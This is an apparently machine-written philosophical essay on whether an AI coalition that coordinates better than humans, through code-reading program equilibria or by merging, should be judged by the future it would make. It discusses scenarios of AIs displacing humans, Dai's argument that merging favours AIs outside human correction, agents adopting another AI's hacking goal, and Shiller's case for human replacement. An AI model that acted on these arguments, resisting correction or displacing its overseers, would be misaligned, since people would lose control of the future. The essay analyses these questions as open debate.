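# Should an AI coalition that coordinates better than humans be judged by the future it would make?

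## The question, and why AIs might coordinate better than humans

Since the 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the possibility that AI systems will cooperate with one another far better than humans do, and so win control of the future. They mostly treat this as a danger and ask how to avert it. Treating it as a danger raises the moral question of whether such an outcome would be bad and, if so, exactly why.

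Suppose many AIs come to run factories, laboratories and trading firms, each with different goals. One pursues mathematical theorems, another market share, and another something no human would think of wanting. They still make deals with each other and keep them, and they lose almost nothing to fraud, litigation or war. Humans lose a lot to all three, so they fall behind, and after some decades the AIs run nearly everything. Perhaps nobody dies, and perhaps the deals even leave humans a share, though nothing so far guarantees it.

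Coordination here means agents choosing actions together so that each does better than if all had acted separately. An AI coalition is a group of AIs that make and keep agreements with one another, even if their goals differ. Displacement means humans losing control of the future. AIs might take control by force, win it by competing, or be given it by humans. Humanity might or might not die out afterwards.

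Most people admire coordination, which makes this case awkward for them. In wars, arms races and overfishing, everyone involved could have done better by making an agreement and keeping it. People who regret these outcomes tend to think that a group which can do so has got something right. The AI coalition does it better than any human society, yet most of the same people would want it to lose. Their views may be consistent. Customers of a price-fixing cartel can see that its members cooperate well and still wish they were worse at it, because the cartel raises prices. Opponents of the AI coalition also need to say what they object to, and they could give several quite different answers.

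One complaint is that the takeover would wrong somebody. AIs that broke promises to humans, seized their property or killed them would wrong those humans, however well things went later.

Another concern is that the resulting future would be a poor one. That depends in part on whether the AIs are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake, as most people think a dog's do. AIs that coordinate equally well could fill a galaxy with thriving moral patients or with machinery and no moral patients at all.

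Whether a future is good also depends on whose standard is used. A future that perfectly satisfies the coalition's goals is good by the coalition's standard, but a human might find nothing worth having in it. How fairly a coalition acts also doesn't determine how good a future it makes. It could swindle humanity and then build an excellent future, or it could honour every contract, win fairly, and fill the future with paperclips, the standard example in this literature of a worthless goal.

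### The problem that coordination solves

Game theorists study failures of coordination with a model called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

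If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason correctly both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because each player still gains by breaking the promise.

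Humans have ways around this, such as dealing with the same people repeatedly, guarding their reputations, and paying for courts and police. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, points out that people can only partly read what others intend from cues such as face, posture or voice, and fall back on costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. These devices work some of the time and use up part of the gain they protect. A group that could reach the outcome of 3 apiece reliably and cheaply would have an advantage over everyone else in every dealing with this structure.

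### Three ways AIs could solve it

Programs can read each other's code before deciding how to treat each other, an option people lack. The simplest program to use this is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If either player swaps its CliqueBot for anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who made the swap gets 1 at most. Neither player can do better by changing only its own program, so game theorists call the pair a program equilibrium.

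One extra space in an otherwise identical program is enough to stop CliqueBot from cooperating with it. FairBot instead cooperates if and only if it can prove, as a theorem of ordinary arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system in which the programs search for proofs can itself prove this conditional, "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem states that whenever such a system can prove a conditional of this form, it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and each gets 3.

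FairBot as described may search forever, but a version that gives up after proofs of a certain length also cooperates with its copy, provided the limit is high enough. It can't be exploited either. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that such a program cooperates only when it has a proof that the other side will too, and if the proof system proves only truths, the other side does. The paper also shows that, counterintuitively, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other side will defect ends up defecting against its copy if the search limit is high enough, so each earns 1 instead of the 3 that FairBot earns with its copy. The argument is the same as before, with "both defect" in place of "both cooperate".

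Full access to the other side's code is an extreme assumption. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory into a form that a computer can check, then relaxes the assumption by giving each program only partial information about its opponent. An AI might know, for instance, how another AI answers test questions, or just that both come from the same model family. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that players could sustain in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs replaced less successful ones in a population.

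Practice used to lag well behind the theorems. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analysing the opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have since made reading code easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 human-written programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten straight rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model they tried, from 2025, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code.

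The second mechanism, merging, goes further than a conditional promise. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they spend money on bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which removes some of these problems but adds a new one, because managers and employees pursue their own ends inside the larger firm. Dai observed that two AIs face the same choice but can merge without that drawback. They can build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, transfer all their information and property to it, and leave it to act. Each of them has to verify the new AI's goal only once, during construction. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is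 running, which is necessary for deals between programs that read each other's code.

In symbols, let U1 and U2 be the two AIs' utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes by how much each AI wants them. The joint AI maximises

wU1 + (1 − w)U2,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the parties settle by bargaining. (The two scores need a common scale first, since doubling every number in U1 has the same effect as giving it more weight.) The formula has a pedigree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that when two parties share the same beliefs, an agent serves them efficiently, in the sense that no other policy would be better for one without being worse for the other, by maximising a fixed weighted sum of this kind.

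The formula fails when the parties hold different beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of a robot dividing a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom scores no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give everything to Alice when the cake is red and everything to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot with a fixed w cannot carry it out, because once it has seen the cake the colour makes no difference to either score, and at equal weights it always cuts the cake in half. Dai's 2008 recipe, which averages the parties' beliefs as well as their goals, has the same defect. Efficient merging requires weights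 that shift over time towards whichever party predicted better. This complicates the contract for an AI coalition, but AIs that can build a joint agent can presumably build one whose weights shift.

Dai concluded from the argument that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent remained. He noted that the process could stall among minds that can rewrite themselves but cannot merge. They might all agree to adopt a common goal and have a trusted third party check that everyone has done so, but when only two blocs are left, there is no third party to check.

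The last way AIs might coordinate better than humans is by being copies of one another, which doesn't require them to have utility functions. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai starts by asking why companies stop growing. Size brings savings, but the costs of getting people to work together rise faster than headcount. Employees shirk, managers build empires, departments hide information from each other, and the firm pays for monitoring to limit the damage. Dai traces most of this to differences in what people want. If a company were staffed entirely by AIs that all tried to do what the chief executive wants, those costs would almost vanish, and the company could grow far beyond the size at which they would stop a human firm. Dai wrote that, considering output alone, he could not see why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

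A company like that still answers to a human, but the saving comes from the workers' common purpose, so copies that answered to nobody would get it too. Copying a model does not guarantee a common purpose, however. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, imagines two instances of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told to book the same trip to Copenhagen. Although they run on identical software, they could be either colleagues or rivals.

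### War, law and safety

The value of being able to bind oneself is clearest in war. Commenters on another of Dai's 2019 posts, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, discussed a case in which country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, both sides know it, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on nine of the ten faces. Each country would have the same chance of winning as before and would save $1 trillion.

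But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack even if B wins the roll, because A's army is as strong as it was before, and if war looked worthwhile to A then, it still does. A's overall chance of taking B rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and B's chance of survival falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. B might therefore prefer to fight straight away. This costs B an extra $0.9 trillion on average and raises its chance of survival by nine percentage points, which is worthwhile if B values its independence at more than $10 trillion. B could also surrender in exchange for a payment that makes up for the one-in-ten chance it gives away, but A could take the payment back once it governs B.

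The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to war, and that essentially two things can stop rational states from reaching it. They have private information about their strength and resolve, with a motive to lie about it, or they cannot credibly commit to honouring the deal. AIs might overcome both obstacles. An AI that can open its code and memory to inspection could show that it isn't bluffing. And two AIs in the position of A and B could merge, with a weight of about 0.9 on A's goals, after which neither would have an army left to fight over the settlement.

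They would still have to agree on the weight. A might demand 0.95 while B insists that A take no more than 0.85. If each commits to its demand before hearing the other's, they can end up at war, even though both would have preferred either figure. The prisoner's dilemma is easier to solve because both players prefer the same alternative and lack only a way to trust each other. Code inspection and merging solve the problem of trust, but it is much less clear that they, or greater intelligence, solve the problem of dividing the gains.

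Dai's post draws two practical conclusions. The first responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who compared humans in an age of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees need the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect property, even if the locals do not share their values. They are safest where the same law protects them and keeps the peace among the locals. Dai replied that AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If so, humans would be relying on a legal system that the AIs no longer use.

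The argument is weaker for AIs that coordinate well without merging completely. Agents with separate aims and unequal strength, including the strong ones, have often lost less through law and compromise than they would have by fighting. A group within a society can also cooperate unusually well without making its courts collapse. Dai's conclusion holds only if nearly all the AIs that matter merge.

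His other conclusion, which may be more troubling, is about safety research. Many researchers want AIs to be corrigible, which means that an AI lets humans shut it down or change how it works. If a corrigible AI merged with another AI and humans could still alter the result, the other party would have no assurance that its share of the goal would last. If humans lost that power, the AI would no longer be corrigible. A corrigible AI therefore seems unable to merge with one that isn't. If merging is a large competitive advantage, AIs that remain under human control will miss out on it. Competition would then tend to favor a coalition of AIs that answer to no human, even if nobody set out to build one.

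### Doubts about the premise

Most of this theory deals with short programs or with agents whose goals are written as a formula. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, made of enormous numbers of numerical settings that training adjusts until the outputs are right. A network may have no separate part that holds its goals and could be extracted and averaged with another's. Reading such a system's "code" is a little like reading a brain scan. Levine remarks that even the engineers who build these systems can often follow their thinking only through the text the systems produce while reasoning. To read a network well enough to trust it, an AI would need much better tools than engineers have had, and it would need to know that the network it was shown was the one actually in use.

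In the discussion under the post, Dai's side gave two answers. First, AIs might not have to write their goals down. They might isolate the parts of their networks that encode those goals and train a new system on a weighted average of the outputs. Second, if some AIs have goals too tangled to isolate, others may be nearly as intelligent and have goals that can be isolated, and those AIs would merge and outcompete the rest. The second answer depends on the assumption that such AIs would be nearly as intelligent, for which nobody offered evidence. In a more modest version of merging, AIs would negotiate the design of a new system and build it together, somewhat as parents raise a child. This avoids the problem because it needs no formula for the AIs' goals, but it gives up the precision that made merging look much better than a treaty.

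Courts and reputation may be less effective at making AIs keep their promises than they are with people. A human has one body and can't easily hide from a court, but a program that can copy itself to any computer in the world could break an agreement and keep running elsewhere. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) adds that people can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to lose, and others have little reason to trust its assurances unless something like a contract backs them. AIs may also differ from one another in their goals and ways of thinking far more than humans do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. These problems matter in the period before AIs can merge, when they would have to rely on roughly the same devices that humans use. They don't apply to two AIs that have already merged.

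A more general argument for AI coordination does not depend on any one mechanism. Designers, or competition between designs, will eventually try out a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will be much better at cooperating than humans, and people and AIs will look for them because cooperation is useful. One objection from evolutionary biology is that freeloaders can exploit a group of cooperators by taking the benefits and giving nothing back. FairBot is a reasonable reply, since freeloaders gain nothing from it. However, the argument does not establish when these more cooperative minds will appear.

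Some critics of Dai's argument expect AIs to get better at coordinating step by step. They think that if humans lose control, it will probably happen when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people, long before any flawless coalition exists. On this view, AIs would gain power gradually, and humans could see the harms and pull back. The evidence on current systems is too mixed to predict when any of this would happen. Cooperation rates in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), and coding agents did much worse together than alone in *CooperBench* (2026). But Levine notes that by July 2026, hundreds of AI agents had adopted another AI's goal of hacking a website.

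Gradual change would give humans more warning, but not necessarily a way to avoid displacement. Levine describes a slow form of displacement in which competition pushes firms and governments to delegate to systems they do not understand, and those that decline lose ground to those that accept. Institutions that served human interests because humans staffed them also begin to drift away from those interests. Even when a step is visible, refusing it can put any single firm or country at a disadvantage. AIs could displace humans without cooperating especially well with one another. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru fought one another during the conquest and still won.

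## The view that good coordination earns approval

The members of an efficient AI coalition keep their promises to one another, leave each other's property alone and settle disputes without fighting. People have long urged each other to behave this way and have often failed to do so. The AIs therefore seem to deserve some credit for succeeding, and humans who resent losing to them seem like a badly run firm complaining about a well-run competitor.

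On this view, the AIs would earn credit for how they treat each other. Winning alone would not earn it, since the Spanish conquerors won while fighting one another. In its strongest form, the view is that the rules that make coordination possible are the rules of morality, or a large part of them. Agents who follow those rules more reliably would then be morally better to that extent.

### Morality as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma

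The philosopher David Gauthier worked this idea out in detail. He was a contractarian, meaning he thought moral rules get their authority from an agreement that rational people would make for their own benefit. He wanted to show that even someone who cares about nobody else has reason to accept such rules.

In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), Gauthier lets his egoist have any goals, provided they don't have to be connected to anyone else's. He thinks such a person does well when the world does not react to his choices, as when a shopper faces fixed prices. The egoist has a harder problem when he deals with people who are trying to anticipate him. Suppose Jane wants to go to Ann's party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane goes. To decide, each has to guess the other's choice, which itself depends on a guess about theirs. Gauthier argues that when egoists have to adapt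 to each other, they end up further from their goals than some people who are not egoists. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two egoists get a payoff of 1 each, while two people who are willing to restrain themselves get 3 each.

Gauthier developed the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, reduces the book's main argument to two steps. First, it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people who have the same disposition, because no other practical option brings more utility from dealing with them. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier calls someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser. She keeps an agreement even when she could gain by breaking it, but only with people who would do the same for her.

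Gauthier's argument works only if people can tell who is a constrained maximiser. Suppose everyone is one except a single cheat who pretends to be. An honest member gets 3 from each dealing. The cheat gets 5 if the pretence works and 1 if it fails, because the other side then defects too. If the pretence works with probability q, the cheat expects 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is more than 3 when q is above one half. The argument is therefore shaky among people who are good at pretending. Among AIs that can read each other's code, q could be close to zero. FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will too, is very nearly a constrained maximiser.

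Another standard doubt is whether people would keep the agreement once they had made it. The philosopher Jean Hampton argued against Thomas Hobbes, Gauthier's predecessor, that if rational people cannot cooperate before they make a contract, the same reasoning will lead them to break it afterwards. Gauthier answered that people can retrain themselves to stop putting their own interest first, provided they live among others who have done so. Many commentators doubt this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*. But an AI that can rewrite its own code might give itself this disposition directly, and if two AIs merged into a third, neither would remain to break the agreement.

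Gauthier's theory may fit AIs better than it fits the people he wrote it for. He derived morality from rationality and the gains from cooperation, without relying on sympathy or anything else peculiar to humans, so someone who accepts the theory would find it hard to exclude AIs. On his terms, a coalition of transparent AIs that can bind themselves might be the most moral society that has ever existed, at least in how its members treat each other.

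The terms of the agreement matter too. The social contract theorist John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they were. Since none could tell themselves apart from the rest, they would have nothing to bargain over, and one person's choice could stand for everyone's. Gauthier's bargainers know exactly who they are, what they own and what they want. An AI that did not know whether it would turn out to be an AI or a human would have a selfish reason to want rules that were decent to both, but Gauthier's AI has no such reason.

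He did limit what the parties may bring to the bargain, allowing only what they got without making others worse off. In 2013 he also proposed a rule for dividing the gains, which is to choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. Suppose Ann could gain at most 40 from cooperating, and Bob at most 20. One deal gives Ann 20 and Bob 10, half of the maximum in each case. Another gives Ann 32 and Bob 5, which is 80 percent of her maximum and 25 percent of his. The second deal creates more in total, 37 against 30, but the rule selects the first. The rule treats the parties to the bargain fairly, but it gives nothing to anyone outside it.

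Some critics say Gauthier gets the right behaviour for the wrong reason. On his theory, a constrained maximiser who cheats a partner has misjudged his own interests, so he has reason to be annoyed with himself but not to feel guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of Gauthier's reply is psychological, that living under fair terms shapes people's character so that they come to care about more than the terms. That is a plausible hope for humans, who evolved in small groups and get attached to those they work with, but only a guess for an AI with an arbitrary goal.

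### What strangers would agree to call good

Critch, a mathematician who runs the company Encultured AI and worked on several of the results about cooperating programs, takes a different route from coordination to something like morality. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) starts from a kind of puzzle that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but the phone network fails before they can settle where or when. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each person picks it because it is what the other would most expect them to pick. A solution that stands out in this way is called a Schelling point.

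Critch applies the same reasoning to questions. Let Q be a question with a fixed list of answers, and P a population. S(P,Q) is the question of which answer to Q members of P would give most often if each had to reply alone and they all knew that everyone was trying to match the most common reply. People asked whether Asia is big may wonder what to compare it with, but if they had to match everyone else's answer, they would readily say yes. Critch adds that this is easier in larger groups, where a leading answer is more predictable. Cautious people then become more willing to commit to it, which makes it more predictable still.

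Critch next chooses a "cosmically general" population G, which includes all plausible kinds of intelligent civilization, and writes C(Q) for S(G,Q). Members of G share no history, language or biology, but they all belong to civilizations that survived and grew, so Critch thinks they would look for answers in what survival and growth require. He gives special weight to norms that help at every scale. A rule against theft, for example, is useful between two people, two cities or two planets. Civilizations with rules like this can grow larger, so their members make up more of G.

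Critch's main example is theft, which he defines, roughly, as taking resources from an agent capable of coordination, without permission and in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. It is easy to imagine a civilization that condemns theft, because nobody can carry out a long plan if the materials keep disappearing. But a lasting civilization that openly treats theft as good is hard to imagine, since its members would all have to devote much of their resources to guarding what they have. Members of G would notice this difference and expect each other to notice it, so "bad" is the obvious reply when they try to match one another's answers. Critch argues in the same way that "good" is the reply about trade that benefits both sides.

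These verdicts hold only other things being equal, so theft counts against a plan, but the plan could still be right overall. More importantly, Critch warns repeatedly that "Schelling-good" does not mean "good". Calling something Schelling-good means predicting how a population would reply in a hypothetical game. He grew up near communities where everyone would have known that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", but most people had it anyway. Members of an AI coalition could likewise know that theft is Schelling-bad and still steal.

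Critch's framework supports a ruthless coalition much less than its basis in coordination might suggest. He thinks members of G would answer, among other things, that it is bad for one civilization to destroy another and bad to permanently exclude either humans or AIs as potential partners. A coalition that robbed humanity could not claim approval under Critch's framework, however well its members treated each other.

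One commenter on the essay suggested that members of G, if asked whether to follow their own conscience or the cosmic answer, would choose their own conscience. Critch accepted that people should act on their own considered morality and asked only that they count Schelling-goodness among the considerations. He thinks this matters because following Schelling-good norms makes an agent recognisable to strangers as a trustworthy partner, and because humans and AIs that pay some attention to these norms are less likely to destroy each other.

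### Objections to Schelling goodness

Much could depend on exactly which minds are in the population G and how much weight each has. A reader from Paris said he first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he put the puzzle to Google's Gemini, it gave the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Even two groups of humans, then, may differ about Paris.

Another commenter argued that Critch had asked an unnatural question. Members of a civilization that robs its neighbours would agree that "bad" is the common answer about stealing in general, but they would say that he had combined two different activities. If asked about each separately, they would expect to converge on "do not steal from members" and "do steal from outsiders". Critch replied that theft between groups is theft at the next scale up. The groups are themselves members of a larger system, which can thrive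 on trade or collapse from internal fighting. He conceded that if the question were whether it is better to steal from outsiders or from members, the answer might be outsiders.

His reply is persuasive when the larger system contains other groups worth trading with, because the robbers then lose something by robbing. But a coalition that already controls the Earth has no such groups at the next scale up, unless it expects to meet aliens. A third commenter similarly worried that norms of fairness are less likely to extend to strangers if one company takes over the world and can ignore everyone else than if power is widely spread and civilizations still have larger scales of cooperation ahead of them.

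Wei Dai, whose arguments about merging AIs began much of this discussion, doubted that every civilization would treat theft as a moral question. Dai uses AI agents to write software, and constantly shuts down those that have gone wrong and reclaims their computing resources. The agents do the same to their sub-agents. Dai imagined a civilization made up only of such agents, all serving one superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. Its members might think it good to take things without asking, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or the question might never occur to them. Perhaps "stealing is bad" matters to humans only because their aims differ from one another's and they cannot easily create a loyal agent to make full use of whatever they seize.

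Critch asked how often Dai intervened. If someone overrides an agent at more than half of its steps, he said, it is more natural to treat the person and the program as one system than to call the program a separate agent. He also said he had chosen theft because of his work on a mathematical description of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, not because humans happen to care about it. He had noticed that agents only last where others tend to respect their boundaries, and "stealing" was the nearest English word for taking something out through such a boundary.

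This explains where Critch got the concept, but Dai's civilization still seems possible. That civilization also closely resembles the merged coalition, the kind of AI society that would coordinate best. Agents that share one goal don't need a rule against theft among themselves. This matters for anyone who praises a coalition for obeying the norms of cooperation, because the best-coordinated coalition might not need those norms and so might have no practice in applying them to others.

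Another commenter suggested that civilizations, asked whether it is good or bad to exploit sentient beings who have no power, would converge on "good". Critch disagreed. He thought that any sentient being might one day become powerless, so most would want a norm of mercy as a kind of insurance and would expect others to want it too. The commenter pointed out that nobody has arrived to make humans behave better on Earth. Critch replied that a norm can be widely recognised without being enforced, and speculated that outsiders might be watching how humans treat weaker creatures, or might judge them for it later. He was less confident about a norm of mercy than about one against theft. The argument from insurance also appeals only to those who can imagine needing mercy, and an AI coalition in secure control of everything around it might not.

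A bolder version of the view appears in a 2026 dialogue on the website LessWrong, in which tutor vals and davidad discuss whether advanced AIs would converge on good values. davidad, who directs a research programme on safe AI at the British funding agency ARIA, believes that minds in different universes can cooperate on which worlds to simulate without contact, by working out what the others would choose. davidad takes the ethical ways of life to be those that the largest coalition of such minds wants to simulate and embody, and calls keeping recognisably human systems in control of the future an "anti-goal".

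But the largest coalition in this theory spans universes, so a group does not qualify just by winning power on a planet. davidad expects the coalition to benefit all its members, because minds in different universes cannot use force against each other and have only mutual benefit to offer. AIs on Earth can use force against humans, so that reasoning does not apply to them. One reader called the theory a promissory note and asked whether "largest coalition" has a stable definition and whether what it favours is compatible with human flourishing in the near future. Both questions need answers before anyone gives up control of a planet because of the theory.

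### Robbers who are just to one another

Plato noticed the basic difficulty in the first book of the *Republic*, where Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, who thinks that injustice is stronger than justice. Socrates asks whether a city, an army or a band of robbers could achieve anything if its members wronged each other, and Thrasymachus admits that they could not. So even robbers must be just to one another, and completely unjust people could do nothing together.

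In Plato's Republic, Socrates argues that even a band of robbers can't act together unless its members treat each other justly, and he counts this in favor of justice. But the villagers they rob would be better off if the robbers quarrelled over the loot, just as a cartel's customers would be better off if its members stopped cooperating.

Real societies have had arrangements like the robbers'. The philosopher Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people kept an agreement, usually unspoken, to value their own lives above those of others, deny others political power and consider themselves more intelligent. Carole Pateman had made a similar argument about men and women. Contractarians reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that excluding women and non-white people was irrational because they can contribute to cooperation and benefit from it.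 This is right as far as it goes, but it makes oppression wrong because it wastes useful partners. That offers much less protection to severely disabled people or animals, who may have little to trade, and humans might one day have little to trade with AIs.

A contract can still protect outsiders if an insider insists on it. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Rosko then has a moral claim on Jane, although he cannot bargain. Similarly, if a few members of an AI coalition cared about humans, they could demand protection for humans as part of the deal. Humans would then depend on those members continuing to care and having enough bargaining power to get the others to agree.

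Raemon (2020), in *Morality as "Coordination" vs "Altruism"*, separates two reasons for condemning an act that ordinary moral talk mixes together. Lying, stealing and killing are bad partly because they ruin people's ability to work together, and partly because they harm the victim. Raemon divides victims into members of one's own group, outsiders one might trade with, and the powerless. A tribe whose members betray each other has nothing to spare for anyone else. Once its members cooperate, the tribe may notice that it would do better by trading with its neighbours than by stealing their sheep. Self-interest can bring about both changes, but the tribe will often need empathy or principle to stop mistreating slaves or others who cannot strike back.

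The most reasonable case for giving coordination some credit, found in Raemon's account, is that generosity usually depends on it. People at war with each other rarely build hospitals for strangers. But a group can be superbly organised without ever becoming generous, and an AI coalition could complete the first two stages perfectly without starting the third. A commenter replied that both kinds of morality may express one deeper notion of what is good or bad. Even if they do, someone can have plenty of one kind and none of the other, as Plato's robbers did.

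The example of the robbers also raises the question of whether coordination is good in itself, as honesty and courage are often thought to be, or only a means. Immanuel Kant remarked that coolness makes a scoundrel both more dangerous and more abominable. Loyalty among robbers seems similar. People can admire loyalty in the abstract, and even wish their own side had more of it, while thinking that in the robbers it makes everything worse.

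Human cooperation may be valuable for more than its results. Friends who keep a promise when nobody could check are showing goodwill, which people tend to value for its own sake. Hampton doubted that people who saw cooperation only as a source of profit could keep their agreements at all. AIs might be able to, since FairBot requires no goodwill. If the virtue in cooperation lies in trust and goodwill, the coalition could get better results than every human society and still have less of that virtue than an ordinary marriage.

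Two hypothetical planets are inhabited only by machines that feel nothing. On one, the machines fight endlessly over iron ore. On the other, they have divided the ore by treaty and are turning it all into paperclips. Someone who thinks coordination is good in itself should prefer the second planet. Most people probably won't have a strong preference, which suggests that they value coordination mainly for what it produces and who benefits. If so, they can consistently admire it among humans and fear it among AIs.

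### How much better coordination is worth

Treating coordination as a means makes it possible to calculate how much it contributes. Suppose that humans, if they stayed in control, would realise 50 percent of what their resources could yield and lose the rest to conflict and missed deals. The AI coalition would realise 95 percent. Let a unit of human use be worth 1, and a unit of AI use be worth w. The human future is then worth 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, and the coalition's future is worth 0.95w. The coalition's is better only when

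w > 0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53.

So a coalition that wastes almost nothing can make a better future than humans even if each unit it uses does somewhat less good. If w is 0.7, its future is worth about 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the humans' future. If w is 0.4, its future is worth 0.38, which is less than the humans'. The percentages are invented, but the threshold for w is always the humans' share divided by the coalition's. Even a coalition that wasted nothing would need w to be above 0.50. If humans learned to realise 80 percent, the threshold for the original coalition would rise to about 0.84.

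The calculation can also treat coordination as good in itself by adding a bonus b for each unit of resources that anyone uses without waste. The human future is then worth 0.50(1 + b), and the coalition's is worth 0.95(w + b). With a bonus of 0.1, the threshold for w falls only from 0.53 to 0.48. If the coalition's products are worthless (w = 0), its future is better only if b is greater than 0.50 / 0.45, or about 1.1. Few people who admire coordination would accept a bonus that large, because it values the mere absence of waste more than the good that humans do with the same resources.

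An example in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that 50 percent may be far too high for humans. In the example, people can spend their resources on things that only they value or on a shared good that everyone values. Acting separately, each spends privately and gets a utility of 1. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets 1,000. Without that agreement, they realise a thousandth of what they could, and the coalition would need a w of only about 0.001 against them. However, the trade is possible only if people have some goals in common as well as private ones, and Forethought does not assume that they do. Humans could also make the trade themselves, so the example is at least as good a reason to improve human agreements as it is to welcome the coalition.

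The calculation does not require w to be positive, and w would be negative if the AIs did more harm than good with their resources, for instance by creating large numbers of suffering minds. The table gives the value of an AI future at two levels of coordination, with the human future still worth 0.50.

| Value of a unit of AI use (w) | AIs realise 50 percent | AIs realise 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
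| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.475 |

When w is 1, better coordination among the AIs adds 0.45 to the value of the future. When w is 0, it makes no difference. When w is −0.5, it nearly doubles the harm, and humans would have reason to hope that the AIs fail to coordinate, just as Plato's villagers have reason to hope that the robbers quarrel.

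## The view that only the value of the future counts

If coordination is only a means, people have to judge the AI coalition by what it would produce. Those who take an impartial view think nothing else about the coalition matters. For them, a future is good if the lives in it go well, whether those lives are human or AI, so they don't object in principle to AIs displacing humans. They would oppose a coalition that filled the galaxy with paperclips but welcome one that filled it with more happiness than humans could have created.

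Utilitarians hold the best-known version of this view. They give equal weight to equal amounts of well-being, whoever has it, as many people try to do for foreigners or for people born two centuries from now. But utilitarians disagree about what well-being is, and this matters a great deal with AIs. Hedonists count only experiences, so for them a coalition that wants paperclips, gets them and feels nothing has made a worthless future. Utilitarians who count satisfied preferences might call the same future excellent, if they think an unfeeling machine can have preferences that matter.

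### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humans should arrange their own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives.

1. Humans will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they choose.
2. They will find it fairly easy to leave out the failings that make human lives worse.
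3. People who can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The resources that keep humans alive would do much more good if people spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity can die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So, once such creatures are possible, humans should bring about their own extinction and leave the resources to them.

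Shiller assumes the first two premises. His artificial creatures could fall in love, write novels and appreciate the beauty of a theorem. Humans can do these things too, but they also age, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly, because evolution favoured traits that kept their ancestors alive, whether or not those traits brought happiness. Someone designing artificial creatures could aim directly at their well-being.

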